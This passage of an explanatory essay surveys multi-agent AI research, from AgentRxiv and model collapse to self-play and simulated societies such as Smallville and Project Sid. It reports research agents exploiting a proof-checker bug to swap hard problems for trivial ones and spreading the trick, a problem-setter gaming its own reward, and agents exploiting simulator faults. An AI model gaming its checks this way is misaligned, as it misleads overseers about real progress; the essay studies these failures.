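In another test, Co-Scientist proposed an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had confirmed this explanation but not published it. But an earlier paper by the team contained an important part of the answer, which made the task easier than it first appeared.

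These tests are evidence that the system can produce worthwhile hypotheses. They are weaker evidence that the tournament picks good ones, because the ideas tested in the laboratory had already done well in it and human experts had helped to choose them. Researchers would have to test some of the losing ideas as well to find out whether it does.

### Agents that read each other's papers

Scientists accumulate knowledge mainly by publishing it. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), Samuel Schmidgall and Michael Moor gave agents an archive for the same purpose. Teams of agents, called laboratories, looked for better ways to instruct a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to solve 500 mathematical problems. Each laboratory wrote up its methods and results as papers and could search the archive for earlier papers.

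Accuracy rose from about 70% to about 78% when a laboratory of agents could read its own earlier papers, and rose less when it couldn't. Three laboratories that shared an archive reached about 80% and progressed faster than isolated ones. This is direct evidence that agents can benefit from a written record even when the underlying models don't change.

Sharing between laboratories added a modest final benefit of about eight problems out of 500, although three laboratories do about three times as much work as one. Choosing the best of many methods on the same set of problems also favours methods that were lucky on that set. When Schmidgall and Moor tried the best method on other tests, it improved performance by an average of 3.3%, compared with more than 11% on the original problems. A more informative experiment would give one laboratory as much computing power as the three combined and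 run long enough to show whether the archive still helped after hundreds of papers.

### When the score is wrong

An archive can spread tricks as easily as discoveries. Cheating spread this way among research agents in a September 2026 study by Paglieri and colleagues. As Genewein and colleagues recount it, the agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When they got stuck, one of them discovered that a bug in the automated proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others learnt of the trick and used it on problems that nobody had solved.

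Some agents tried to warn the conference organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish the cheats or call in the experimenters. A system such as FunSearch has no agents to report cheating, so a program that exploited a bug would become the parent of the next generation.

Larger populations make this problem worse. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 exploits a bug that gives a perfect score. A search with 100 attempts has a 1% chance of finding the bug, while a search with a million attempts will find it about 100 times. Selection then favours the bug over every legitimate solution. A scoring function that is good enough for a small group may therefore be useless for a large one.

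Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty of scoring improving systems the evaluation problem, and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to repeated self-improvement. Good scoring methods have to arrive as fast as the systems improve, and they have to work where no person can judge the answer. One possible solution is to automate test writing, for example by having some agents set problems for others. Another is to use a goal that agents can't exhaust, such as general scientific progress, but such a goal gives feedback so rarely that improvement would be slow and erratic. Neither approach yet provides a practical test of general ability beyond the human level.

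### Training on earlier models' output

Accumulation can also fail when knowledge passes into a new model's parameters, because this kind of copying loses information. Developers still have a reason to add text from older models to the training data, because models are growing faster than the supply of new human text.

Suppose one in every 1,000 texts that a model writes mentions a rare fact, and its successor trains only on 1,000 of the model's texts. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 mentions the fact (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If none does, the successor can't learn it, and neither can any later model that trains only on the successor's output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of decline in a 2024 *Nature* paper and called it model collapse. Over generations, their models first lost rare cases and later produced repetitive or meaningless text.

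Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that the collapse depends on throwing old data away. They analysed a simple statistical model in which each generation learns from noisy data and then produces data for the next. If new data replace the old, the error after n generations is n times the error after one. If each generation instead trains on the original data and everything produced since, the error is at most this many times the error after one:

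1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data. Keeping the original data also prevented collapse in experiments with language models and image generators.

Even if collapse is prevented, a new model improves on the old one only if the generated data are better than what the old model would normally produce. Genewein and colleagues suggest that models could create such data by thinking for longer before they answer, and that their successors could learn to reach the same answers directly. AlphaZero improved this way, but the rules of chess determined who had won. Developers can select training data almost as reliably when a proof checker or a set of tests can reject bad answers. If another model selects the data, the next generation may inherit that model's mistakes as well.

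## Simulated worlds in which agents train one another

AlphaZero could keep learning from its own games because its opponent was a copy of itself that improved at the same rate, so the two stayed evenly matched. Some researchers think the same could happen in a simulated world, where agents would keep setting each other new problems after the problems written by people had run out.

### How a fixed task runs out of lessons

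*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the limit of learning alone with a single-player version of Go. The player puts black stones on an empty board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and after finding it the player has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones makes it ordinary Go, which has occupied millions of people for thousands of years.

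Developers who train agents on fixed tasks have to build new tasks whenever the agents master the old ones, a bottleneck that Leibo and colleagues call the "problem problem". Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about data in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*. A model trained on a fixed body of text can learn only the relationships in that text. An agent acting in a simulated world produces its own data, but if the world is small and never changes, the agent settles into a routine and stops producing new data. Other learning agents can keep the data new by continually changing the world.

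An autocurriculum is a sequence of ever harder challenges that learning agents create for one another. Between two competitors it works like this:

1. One agent finds a strategy that beats what the other is currently doing.
2. The other agent's old behaviour now earns less, so some different behaviour has become worth learning.
3. It learns a reply, including the long series of small actions needed to carry the reply out.
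4. The reply spoils the first agent's strategy, and the first agent has to learn again.

Each agent only tries to win, but its opponent's changes push it into situations it hasn't met before, so neither agent needs curiosity for this to work. The difficulty also stays about right. An untrained agent that played a grandmaster would lose every game and so learn nothing about which of its moves were better.

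Cooperation can produce a similar sequence. If villagers overfish a lake, they may appoint a guard to punish the greedy. But each villager would rather someone else paid the guard, and someone has to watch the guard too. Leibo and colleagues suggest that each such solution creates the next problem, and that this may have driven the growth of human institutions.

### Hide-and-seek and other early experiments

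The best-known experiments predate agents that run on language models. Researchers trained fairly small neural networks from scratch by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually repeats the ones that earn a reward more often.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), teams of one to three agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders gained a point each moment they were all out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers were scored the opposite way. The hiders had the first 40% of each game to prepare, and agents got no points for touching objects.

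| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| At first | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the play area |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and "surf" it to the shelter |
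| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Box surfing surprised them because it relied on a quirk of their simulator, which let an agent propel itself without touching the ground.

These agents taught each other skills that nobody had planned, but the skills were not much use for anything else. Baker and colleagues gave the agents five new tasks with the same kinds of object, such as remembering how many boxes had gone behind a wall. Practice at hide-and-seek helped slightly on three of them. On a fourth, building a shelter around a post, the agents learnt a little more slowly than agents with no experience, even though the hiders had practised building shelters. The researchers also thought the agents would probably never get beyond the six stages, because the environment allowed only a limited number of strategies.

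In the same year, Leibo and others tried a method they called Malthusian reinforcement learning, which lets the size of each group vary. Groups that did well gained members, so a successful strategy led to crowding and became less successful. This pressure pushed agents out of mediocre solutions where single-agent methods got stuck.

Michael Johanson and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2022 that agents could learn to barter. Their agents grew, ate and exchanged two kinds of fruit, and differed in which they could grow and which they liked. Prices moved with supply and demand, and when they differed between regions, some agents began to carry fruit from where it was cheap to where it was expensive. The researchers had not programmed this behavior, but they had built in the ability to make offers, and trading could disappear when they changed such features.

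The Adaptive Agent, which Jakob Bauer and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2023, transferred what it learnt much better than the hide-and-seek agents did. It trained on an enormous range of small tasks in a three-dimensional world and could then work out an unfamiliar task within minutes, about as quickly as people. Most of its training tasks came from a program that generated tasks and picked those that were neither too easy nor too hard. Perhaps varied problems matter more for training than whether other agents create them.

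### Self-play between language models

In self-play, a model plays against itself and learns from the results. For *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way on noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. They then tested the models on eight sets of mostly mathematical questions unrelated to the games.

The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with little training beyond predicting text, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model reached 39.7%. Playing against a fixed opponent also helped less. A model that trained against one of Google's Gemini models went from winning no games to winning 62.5% of them, but its reasoning stopped improving once it had found the opponent's weaknesses.

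The games probably didn't teach the model much mathematics. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the score to 43.4%, and a game with three cards can't contain many mathematical ideas. Liu and colleagues found that the model increasingly worked through cases one by one in both games and mathematics, so the games may have trained a useful habit. They may also have brought out abilities it already had, which any further training would have brought out. Against another Gemini model on six games, the untrained model won 18.7% of the time and the self-play model won 59.5%. The ordinary version of the same model, which its maker had trained to follow instructions, won 57.6% without this practice. Models with more prior training gained much less on the reasoning tests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 2.0 points, and a model that had already trained on reasoning improved by 1.4.

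*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a successor to this work, makes it possible to separate the effects of self-play from those of imitation. A language model wrote 26 new games. Smaller models first imitated games that a larger model had played against itself, then played against themselves. For comparison, some copies of the smaller models instead imitated the larger model's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems. The table gives average scores on 13 reasoning tests.

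| Model | At the start | After imitating ordinary solutions | After imitating games | After imitating games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.8% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 67.2% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1% | 53.7% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

The models' gains from the games carry over to other tasks, but most of those gains came from the larger model, and self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Training on ordinary reasoning problems helped Mistral-Nemo more than training on games. Greater variety raised the first model's score from 59.1% with four families of games to 63.5% with 23, using the same number of recorded games. As with the Adaptive Agent, the variety came from a program that wrote new problems, not from the players.

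Self-play results elsewhere depend just as much on the model. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained models on ranked lists of possible moves and their consequences, which raised an average score across six mathematics tests from 24.1 to 36.6. A model allowed to think at length had little to gain because it was already close to its ceiling in mathematics. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that a reward for winning often teaches tricks that work in only one game. *MARSHAL* (2025) used both cooperative and competitive games and reports that the skills helped models work in teams, though all its games had just two players. Aske Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) had already listed transfer between games as an open question, noting that AlphaZero started from scratch in each game.

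In other systems there is no game, and one copy of a model sets problems for another to solve, which is closer to an autocurriculum. These systems tend to break down. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which the system usually collapsed unless it both filtered its training data and tied its rewards to something real. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work in which a plateau was attributed to a problem-setter that had learnt to game its own reward.

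### Running evolution again

The most ambitious version of the idea would simulate the process that produced human intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument clearly in 2010. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it too. If they can't design an intelligent machine, they could in principle let one evolve inside a computer.

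Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom worked out what this might cost in a 2012 paper, and Bostrom returned to the estimate in *Superintelligence*. Suppose that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time, most of them in insects and other small animals, and that simulating one takes 1,000 operations per second. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to perform this many operations per second:

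10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷

Bostrom's estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second sustained for a year, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. A million AI chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would together perform 10²¹. They would need 10¹⁶ years to complete the middle case of 10³⁷, about 700,000 times the age of the universe.

A programmer might produce intelligence far more efficiently than evolution did. Much of natural selection acted on traits such as immune systems and teeth, and a large animal may take years to produce the next generation. A programmer could select for intelligence directly and start a new generation at once, though nobody knows how much more efficient this would be.

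However, the calculation counts only neurons. On Earth, physics determined what happened when an animal ate a strange leaf or fell out of a tree, but a simulation has to compute such events or leave them out. To leave out the right ones, the programmer would already have to know which features of the environment favored cleverness. The choice matters, because agents in hide-and-seek reached fewer stages when the environment was less varied.

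The argument from evolution also faces a selection effect. Suppose intelligent life arises on only one suitable planet in a trillion. Its inhabitants would look back on an unbroken series of lucky events, just as people on Earth do, and nobody would exist on the other planets to observe the failures. A programmer who simulated one suitable planet would probably get no intelligent life and might have to repeat the run a trillion times. So evolution's success here doesn't show that it would be likely to succeed again.

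Shulman and Bostrom point out that the force of this objection depends on a dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Some philosophers hold that existing at all is evidence for theories that imply many observers, which favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. Others reject this. Evidence from octopuses and crows is less affected by the problem. Observers must descend from animals that became intelligent, but they could exist without these species, whose abilities evolved separately from those of apes. This suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to an octopus isn't extremely unlikely. It is much weaker evidence about the earlier steps, or about the last one from apes to people.

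### A society that starts out intelligent

Marcus Hutter's virtual society avoids most of this computation because its members are intelligent from the beginning. On the same assumption of 1,000 operations per second per neuron, a brain with 10¹¹ neurons takes 10¹⁴ operations per second, and a million brains take 10²⁰. The million chips could then run a million minds at ten times human speed, simulating a thousand years of their history in a century. This estimate leaves out the world they live in, and such a simple model of a neuron may not be enough. But on this estimate, simulating the evolution of a civilisation's members appears to take at least 10¹⁴ times as much computation as simulating the civilisation itself.

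Hutter's 2012 paper, *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If a simulated world and its inhabitants ran a thousand times faster, the inhabitants would notice no difference. People outside would see a thousand years of work arrive in one year, until they could no longer follow it. For the inhabitants to become more intelligent, greater intelligence has to keep giving them an advantage. Hutter thought that competition for computing power might ensure this, so his society depends on an autocurriculum that doesn't stall.

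Training agents against one another could easily stop producing improvement. An agent that always trains against its opponent's latest strategy may learn to play paper against rock, then scissors against paper, then rock against scissors, winning after every change without getting better overall. Throughout training, the models in *SPIRAL* won between 51% and 52% of their games against slightly earlier versions of themselves. Two players improving together could produce that win rate, but so could two players cycling through the same strategies, and only outside tests showed that the models had improved.

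Developers can reduce cycling by training agents against a wide range of old opponents as well as the newest one, which works well in games as rich as Go. Leibo and colleagues think that people escaped such cycles through long cultural memory, which keeps old solutions available to build on. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues are more doubtful about competition alone, arguing that improving players in zero-sum games end up choosing among a few strategies that beat each other in a circle. They expect lasting innovation only where agents also form relationships, learn from one another and join into larger units, and they concede that the multi-agent methods of the time still failed to produce it.

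Even a society that kept improving might be learning to exploit faults in its simulator rather than skills that work in the real world. The hide-and-seek agents found several faults besides surfing, and some hiders left the play area, using boxes as a shield. A civilisation of able minds with centuries to look would presumably find many more. Li and colleagues guard against this by keeping the code that awards points separate, so that a newly written game can't alter it. They also have a second model program each game from its description, and they discard the game if the two programs ever produce different winners. This is a sensible check for a card game, but checking a simulated chemistry or economy requires comparing it with the real one.

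The inhabitants also couldn't discover any physics that the programmers had left out. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues similarly argue that an algorithm with fixed data, even everything people had written before the double-slit experiment, couldn't have predicted the experiment's result, which helped lead to quantum physics. Simulated physicists in a world that ran on Newton's laws would never see the pattern that real light makes, however often they repeated the experiment.

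This limits what a simulated society can learn about nature, but it could still discover a great deal by working from known rules. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet AlphaZero found ways to play that surprised grandmasters. A simulated society could make similar discoveries in mathematics and software, and in engineering where people know the relevant laws but haven't worked out their consequences. For anything else, it would have to ask for experiments in the real world. If each experiment took a month, a society running a thousand times faster than people would wait more than 80 of its own years for each result.

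### Why training may not produce cooperation

The members of a hide-and-seek team shared one reward, so they had no reason to let each other down. In a society whose members have their own interests, cooperation is harder to get. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that more capable agents won't supply it by themselves. (Leibo is one of the authors.)

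They criticize the usual way of building AI, in which developers train and test a model in a world that doesn't respond to it. Once people use the model, others adapt to what it does. They imagine three competing reservation systems in San Francisco that learn to make phantom bookings so that their own users always get a table. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and on a Friday night fully booked restaurants have empty tables while hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though each system has done exactly what its makers asked. A more capable system would exploit such openings faster, giving everyone else a stronger reason to adapt, so its training would go out of date sooner.

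Most groups could settle into several stable patterns of behaviour, some much better for everyone than others. Trivedi and colleagues treat cooperation as the process through which a group arrives at a good one, rather than as a task that an agent can learn to solve alone. They want developers to test agents against others that adapt, and to design institutions along with the agents. Their case against training in isolation is persuasive, but it leaves open whether training among other agents would be enough.

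One experiment suggests that whether agents learn to cooperate depends on which other agents they train with. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate but each does better in any single round by defecting. Agents that trained only against another learner learned to defect. Agents that played half their games against a learner and half against a wide variety of fixed strategies learned to cooperate, provided they were not told which kind of opponent they were facing.

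An agent that meets many kinds of opponent learns to adjust to each one during the game. This makes it open to extortion, because an opponent can behave so that giving in is the agent's best response. When two such agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperating, and further training strengthens this tendency. The result is encouraging for simulated societies, but it comes from a game with two players and two moves.

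*You Only Align Once* (2026) describes a remedy that requires training fewer agents. In teams of ten or fifteen language-model agents, training a fifth of the members to argue for cooperation was enough to raise cooperation in a game to 98–100%. In teams of five, two members had to be trained. Such a minority could perhaps persuade the rest of the team to do other things as well.

Agents sometimes fail to cooperate even when cooperating has no downside for them. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) studied such cases in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* and concluded that greater intelligence alone won't solve the problem. Explicit rules for working together doubled the performance of less competent models, while small rewards for sharing improved models that were able to help but often didn't.

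More varied training worlds may not be enough either. In *Certifying cooperation* (2026), pairs of agents had to get past a beam and reach an exit. Training on more layouts led both agents to succeed on new ones only where neither needed the other's help. On layouts that required cooperation, one agent escaped alone in 86.7% of attempts and both escaped in 0.2%, even after training on 500 such layouts. The agent left behind was usually still alive when time ran out.

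## Simulated human societies built from language models

Training agents from scratch is slow, and the result may not resemble human society at all. Researchers can instead build agents from language models, which already behave roughly like people because they train on an enormous record of what people say and do. They write a character for each agent, put the agents in a shared setting and watch what happens. Such a society might solve problems itself, as human societies do. It might also let its owner predict how real people will react to a new law, product or rumour.

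### Life in Smallville

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built the example that most later work follows. They filled a simulated small town, Smallville, with 25 agents and ran it for two simulated days. All the agents used the same model, GPT-3.5, which keeps no record of earlier requests. The surrounding software therefore had to supply everything that made one agent different from another:

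1. **Profile.** A person writes a paragraph about each character's job, habits and relationships. The software splits it into phrases, which become the agent's first memories.
2. **Memory.** The software keeps a dated list, in plain English, of what the agent does, says and notices nearby.
3. **Retrieval.** Before each decision, the software picks out the memories that seem most useful and shows only those to the model.
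4. **Reflection.** Two or three times a day, the model draws general conclusions from recent memories, and the software adds these to the list.
5. **Planning.** The model sketches the agent's day in five to eight parts, then divides it into hours and finally into blocks of 5 to 15 minutes.
6. **Action.** At each step, the model either continues with the plan or reacts to something new, for example by starting a conversation.
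7. **Shared environment.** A server moves the agents around, keeps track of objects, and tells each agent what is within sight.

Retrieval matters most, because an agent can use only the memories that the model sees. Each memory gets a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The software rescales each part to run from 0 to 1. Recency shrinks by 0.5% for every simulated hour since the software last retrieved the memory, so it falls to 89% of its original value after a day and 43% after a week. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the memory forms, giving a 2 to tidying a room and an 8 to asking someone out on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation.

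Without reflection, an agent named Klaus chose to spend an hour with the neighbour he passed most often, although they had never had a real conversation. With reflection, he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research. Without planning, he ate lunch three times, at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00.

Before the run, the researchers gave an agent named Isabella the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at her café. By the end, twelve other agents had heard about it and five came. Of the seven who didn't come, three said they were busy, and the other four said they were interested but had never put the party in their plans. The number of pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from about 50 to 222, out of a possible 300.

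One hundred people then ranked agents' interview answers by believability. They found the full agents more believable than both versions without reflection, planning or memory and paid workers who had watched a replay and answered in character. But agents that behave believably may not accurately predict what real people will do.

Some of the agents' mistakes came from the model's training. The agents were too polite, and one of them, Isabella, accepted so many suggestions for her party that she eventually said she was interested in English literature. Another agent described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*.

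### Who decides what happens

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes Concordia, a software library from Google that uses a game master, a role borrowed from tabletop games such as Dungeons and Dragons. Agents describe what they want to do in ordinary language, and the game master decides whether they succeed. If an agent says it is making breakfast, for example, the game master determines whether there are any eggs. It also settles conflicts between agents, tells each agent what it can observe, and keeps a strict record of whatever the experiment depends on. In a simulated economy, it tracks everyone's money and can stop an agent from spending more than it has.

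The game master can be a language model, but it can also pass questions to ordinary software, such as a physical or financial model. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version in which researchers assemble the game master from interchangeable components, as they do the other agents.

Agents could exploit faults in a game master, as the hide-and-seek agents exploited faults in their simulator. If the game master is a language model, a newly invented battery works in the simulation whenever the model rates its description as plausible. A society of simulated chemists could therefore get better at writing plausible descriptions without learning any chemistry.

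### Larger societies

For *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera put agents in the game Minecraft. Each agent ran about ten modules at once, so that it could talk while working, and a central module kept its words consistent with its actions. Most experiments had 25 to 50 agents, and the largest that Altera analysed had 500. Altera also ran more than 1,000 agents at once, but this overloaded the server and agents kept failing to respond.

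*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated social media with up to a million agents that could post, comment, follow and repost. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes AgentSociety (2025), a simulated city where over 10,000 agents travel, work and spend money. Its makers used it to study political polarisation, inflammatory messages, a basic income and the effects of a hurricane.

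| Experiment | Agents | Length | What people supplied | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville: party | 25 | 2 simulated days | One agent's plan for a party | Twelve others heard of it and five came |
| Project Sid: jobs | 30 | 20 minutes | The goal of an efficient village, and where to find its farm, mine and forest | Agents took up different jobs and mostly kept them |
| Project Sid: taxes | 29 | 20 minutes | A 20% tax, a voting procedure and three campaigners | Agents voted to change the tax, then paid the new rate |
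| Project Sid: religion | 500 | Over 2 hours | A religion and 20 priests eager to spread it | More and more agents used its key words |
| OASIS: advice to a novelist | 196 | 4 simulated hours | Cautious opinions | The advice became more cautious |
| OASIS: news | 1 million | 3 simulated hours | Four true stories and four false ones | More posts resembled the false stories |

The million agents in OASIS were mostly inactive. The run had 60 steps, and an ordinary agent had a 1% chance of being activated at each one, so about 55% of ordinary agents would never have been activated (0.99⁶⁰). The agents used a small model, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, but the run still took up to a week on 24 high-end chips.

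Some simulations include even more agents by not calling the language model separately for each one. AgentTorch has 8.4 million agents, according to Yang and colleagues, but queries the language model only about types of people, such as those of a certain age or gender. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) gives a still larger number in its title.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) replaces every agent with a simple formula fitted to a language model's answers to a few hundred to a few thousand questions. A laptop can then run a society of any size. Itkin tested the method on eight published simulations, including a model of an economy, and could mostly predict how its errors would change. Where a simple formula gives the same overall result, the agents' ability to reason evidently adds little. Such a simulation may still be a good model of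 a crowd, but it is poor evidence that the agents can think as a group.

### What emerged and what was already there

An outcome can look as though it emerged from a simulated society when the researchers wrote it into the instructions or the model had learned it in training. In Project Sid's tax experiment, Altera wrote the law, told the agents when to pay, and appointed a special agent to run the vote, so the agents' initial payments of about 20% show only that they followed instructions. The campaigners' influence is more interesting. When campaigners opposed taxes, agents in one run voted to cut the rate to between 5% and 10%, and then paid 9%. When Altera prevented the law from changing, payments stayed the same.

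Altera's evidence that the villagers influenced each other's choice of jobs is fairly good. They all had the same personality and goal, but took up different jobs. When Altera removed the module that let villagers track what others were doing, they chose similar jobs and didn't stick to them. The jobs were familiar ones, such as farmer, miner and guard, and the model's training data would have included villages with them. Nobody tested whether specialising made the village more productive.

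The religion was Pastafarianism, a well-known parody, and Altera counted an agent as a convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster". An agent that complained about the Spaghetti Monster would therefore have counted as a convert. The experiment shows that a topic can spread through conversation, but not that the agents' beliefs changed.

Altera acknowledges that its agents can't show how democracy, money or a communication system would first arise, because the underlying models learnt from existing human knowledge. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that agents in a simulation of a real event may repeat what they learnt about it in training, and that long runs may make agents behave more and more alike. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) checks published simulations, including AgentSociety, against a list of criteria for validity.

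Conventions are easier to study because researchers can use ones that mean nothing outside the experiment. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery and colleagues had agents play a naming game. Agents meet in pairs, each picks a name from a list, and they earn a reward if the names match. Each agent remembers only its own recent meetings and can't see the rest of the population.

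Populations of language models settled on shared names with nobody in charge. If two agents each choose at random from ten names, they will match one time in ten. Each match gives both agents a reason to repeat the name, so a name that becomes slightly more common by chance produces more matches and spreads further. The populations also favoured some names over others even when a single agent had no preference, so testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed the bias. According to the summary in *PAVE* (2026), small adversarial minorities could overturn an established convention.

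Here the group did produce something that no member brought to it. But the names were all equally good, so the agents only had to agree. To invent useful institutions, a group would also have to replace a convention everyone follows with a better one that hardly anyone follows yet. The success of small minorities suggests this is possible, but a minority could just as easily push the group towards something worse.

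### How closely simulated people match real ones

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the largest direct comparison of simulated people with real ones. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 reads what one participant said and tries to answer as that person would.

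An earlier version became known for an accuracy of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this meant that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as often as the people themselves did when they answered the same questions two weeks later, not that 85% of the simulations' answers were right. The table shows the current results on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, with the same kind of adjustment in the last column.

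| Method | Matched the person's answer | Divided by the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35.0% | 44% |
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

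The adjustment is reasonable, since a simulation can't be expected to predict answers that people give almost at random. But it makes modest results look impressive. Someone who knew nothing about the participants as individuals could score 75% by predicting the most common answer for everyone. With the interview, the simulation closed half the gap between this baseline and people's own consistency.

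Scores can also exceed 100%. If someone randomly gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, her answers on two occasions will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A simulation that always gave her usual answer would be right 80% of the time and score 118% (0.8 ÷ 0.68).

The simulations predicted personality well but behaviour badly. In the economic games, the simulation with the most information was off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everybody. The simulated people acted more like textbook maximisers of their own earnings than the real people did, and adding data from a two-hour interview didn't help.

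Simulated people also vary less than real ones. When the simulations were given only demographic facts, the standard deviation of their answers was 70% of that for real people. Using interviews and surveys raised it to 87%. A simulated person's politics also predicted their other attitudes more strongly than a real person's did.

A simulation that understates how much people vary can produce a bad forecast even when its average is right. Suppose anger in a city of a million people is normally distributed, and people join a protest if their anger is at least two standard deviations above the average. About 23,000 people would join. With the same threshold, a simulation with 87% of the true standard deviation would predict about 11,000, and one with 70% would predict about 2,000. Riots, bank runs and new fashions often start with unusual people, whom such simulations tend to leave out.

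Across the five experiments, the simulations were good at predicting which treatments would have larger effects (a correlation of 0.92), although five studies are too few for a firm conclusion. But even when given the most information, they typically predicted effects 4.9 times too large. The sample size a study needs is proportional to the inverse square of the effect size, so a researcher who used these predictions to plan a study would recruit only about one twenty-fourth of the people needed.

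Newer models don't necessarily correct these faults. Park and colleagues report that the much older GPT-4o showed little loss of variety when it was given demographic facts. They got better results by training a smaller model on other participants' interviews and answers. It matched 75.2% of survey answers and reduced most of the distortions. But it couldn't predict choices in the economic games either, and predicted the same choice for nearly everyone.

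*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests predictions about groups instead of individuals. Its specialised model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model using demographic facts. Claude models without special training scored 81% to 83%, and they predicted the answers to new questions more accurately than the specialised model. So language models seem to contain information about group opinion that simple statistical models don't capture, and extracting it may not require an elaborate simulation.

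### A society that invents

Nobody appears to have shown that a simulated human society can solve a problem that its underlying model can't. In Project Sid's closest test, 49 explorers searched for Minecraft items for four hours. Together they found about 320 of the roughly 1,000 items in the game before the total levelled off. However, the explorers started too far apart to interact as a society, and all the items were already part of the game.

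OASIS has a more encouraging result. Its agents advised a novelist on whether to risk writing a great book. The same 196 agents gave more varied and helpful advice when they shared the network with 10,000 others, and more helpful advice still with 100,000. They may have benefited from reading more opinions. But another language model judged the advice's helpfulness, and the novelist's question has no checkable answer.

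A realistic society may also be a bad way to organise research, because the more closely it copies human life, the more human limits it copies. Smallville's agents spent much of their computation on breakfast and small talk, and four of them forgot to attend a party they wanted to go to. Research would go better if the agents always turned up and read each other's results. Realism might still be useful if it produced a variety of goals and experience that copies of a model otherwise lack, but long runs may erode that variety.

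Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. Park and colleagues spent thousands of dollars simulating two days in Smallville. If they spent $5,000, simulating a million such agents for the same period would have cost $200 million. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of running a fixed amount of AI work falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, the million-agent simulation would cost about $200,000 after five years.

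A convincing test would give a society problems that outsiders could check, such as open mathematical questions or programs with hidden tests. The same model would also attempt them with an equal budget but without characters or a town. If the society did better, researchers could erase its memories and customs halfway through to see whether it lost its lead. This would show whether the benefit came from what the society had built up or just from many varied attempts.

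Showing that agents can invent an institution would be harder. Researchers could train a model on text with every mention of, say, money removed, and see whether its agents develop something similar when barter becomes inconvenient. A less expensive way would be to build a game that rewards a form of cooperation with no close human equivalent.

### A society that forecasts

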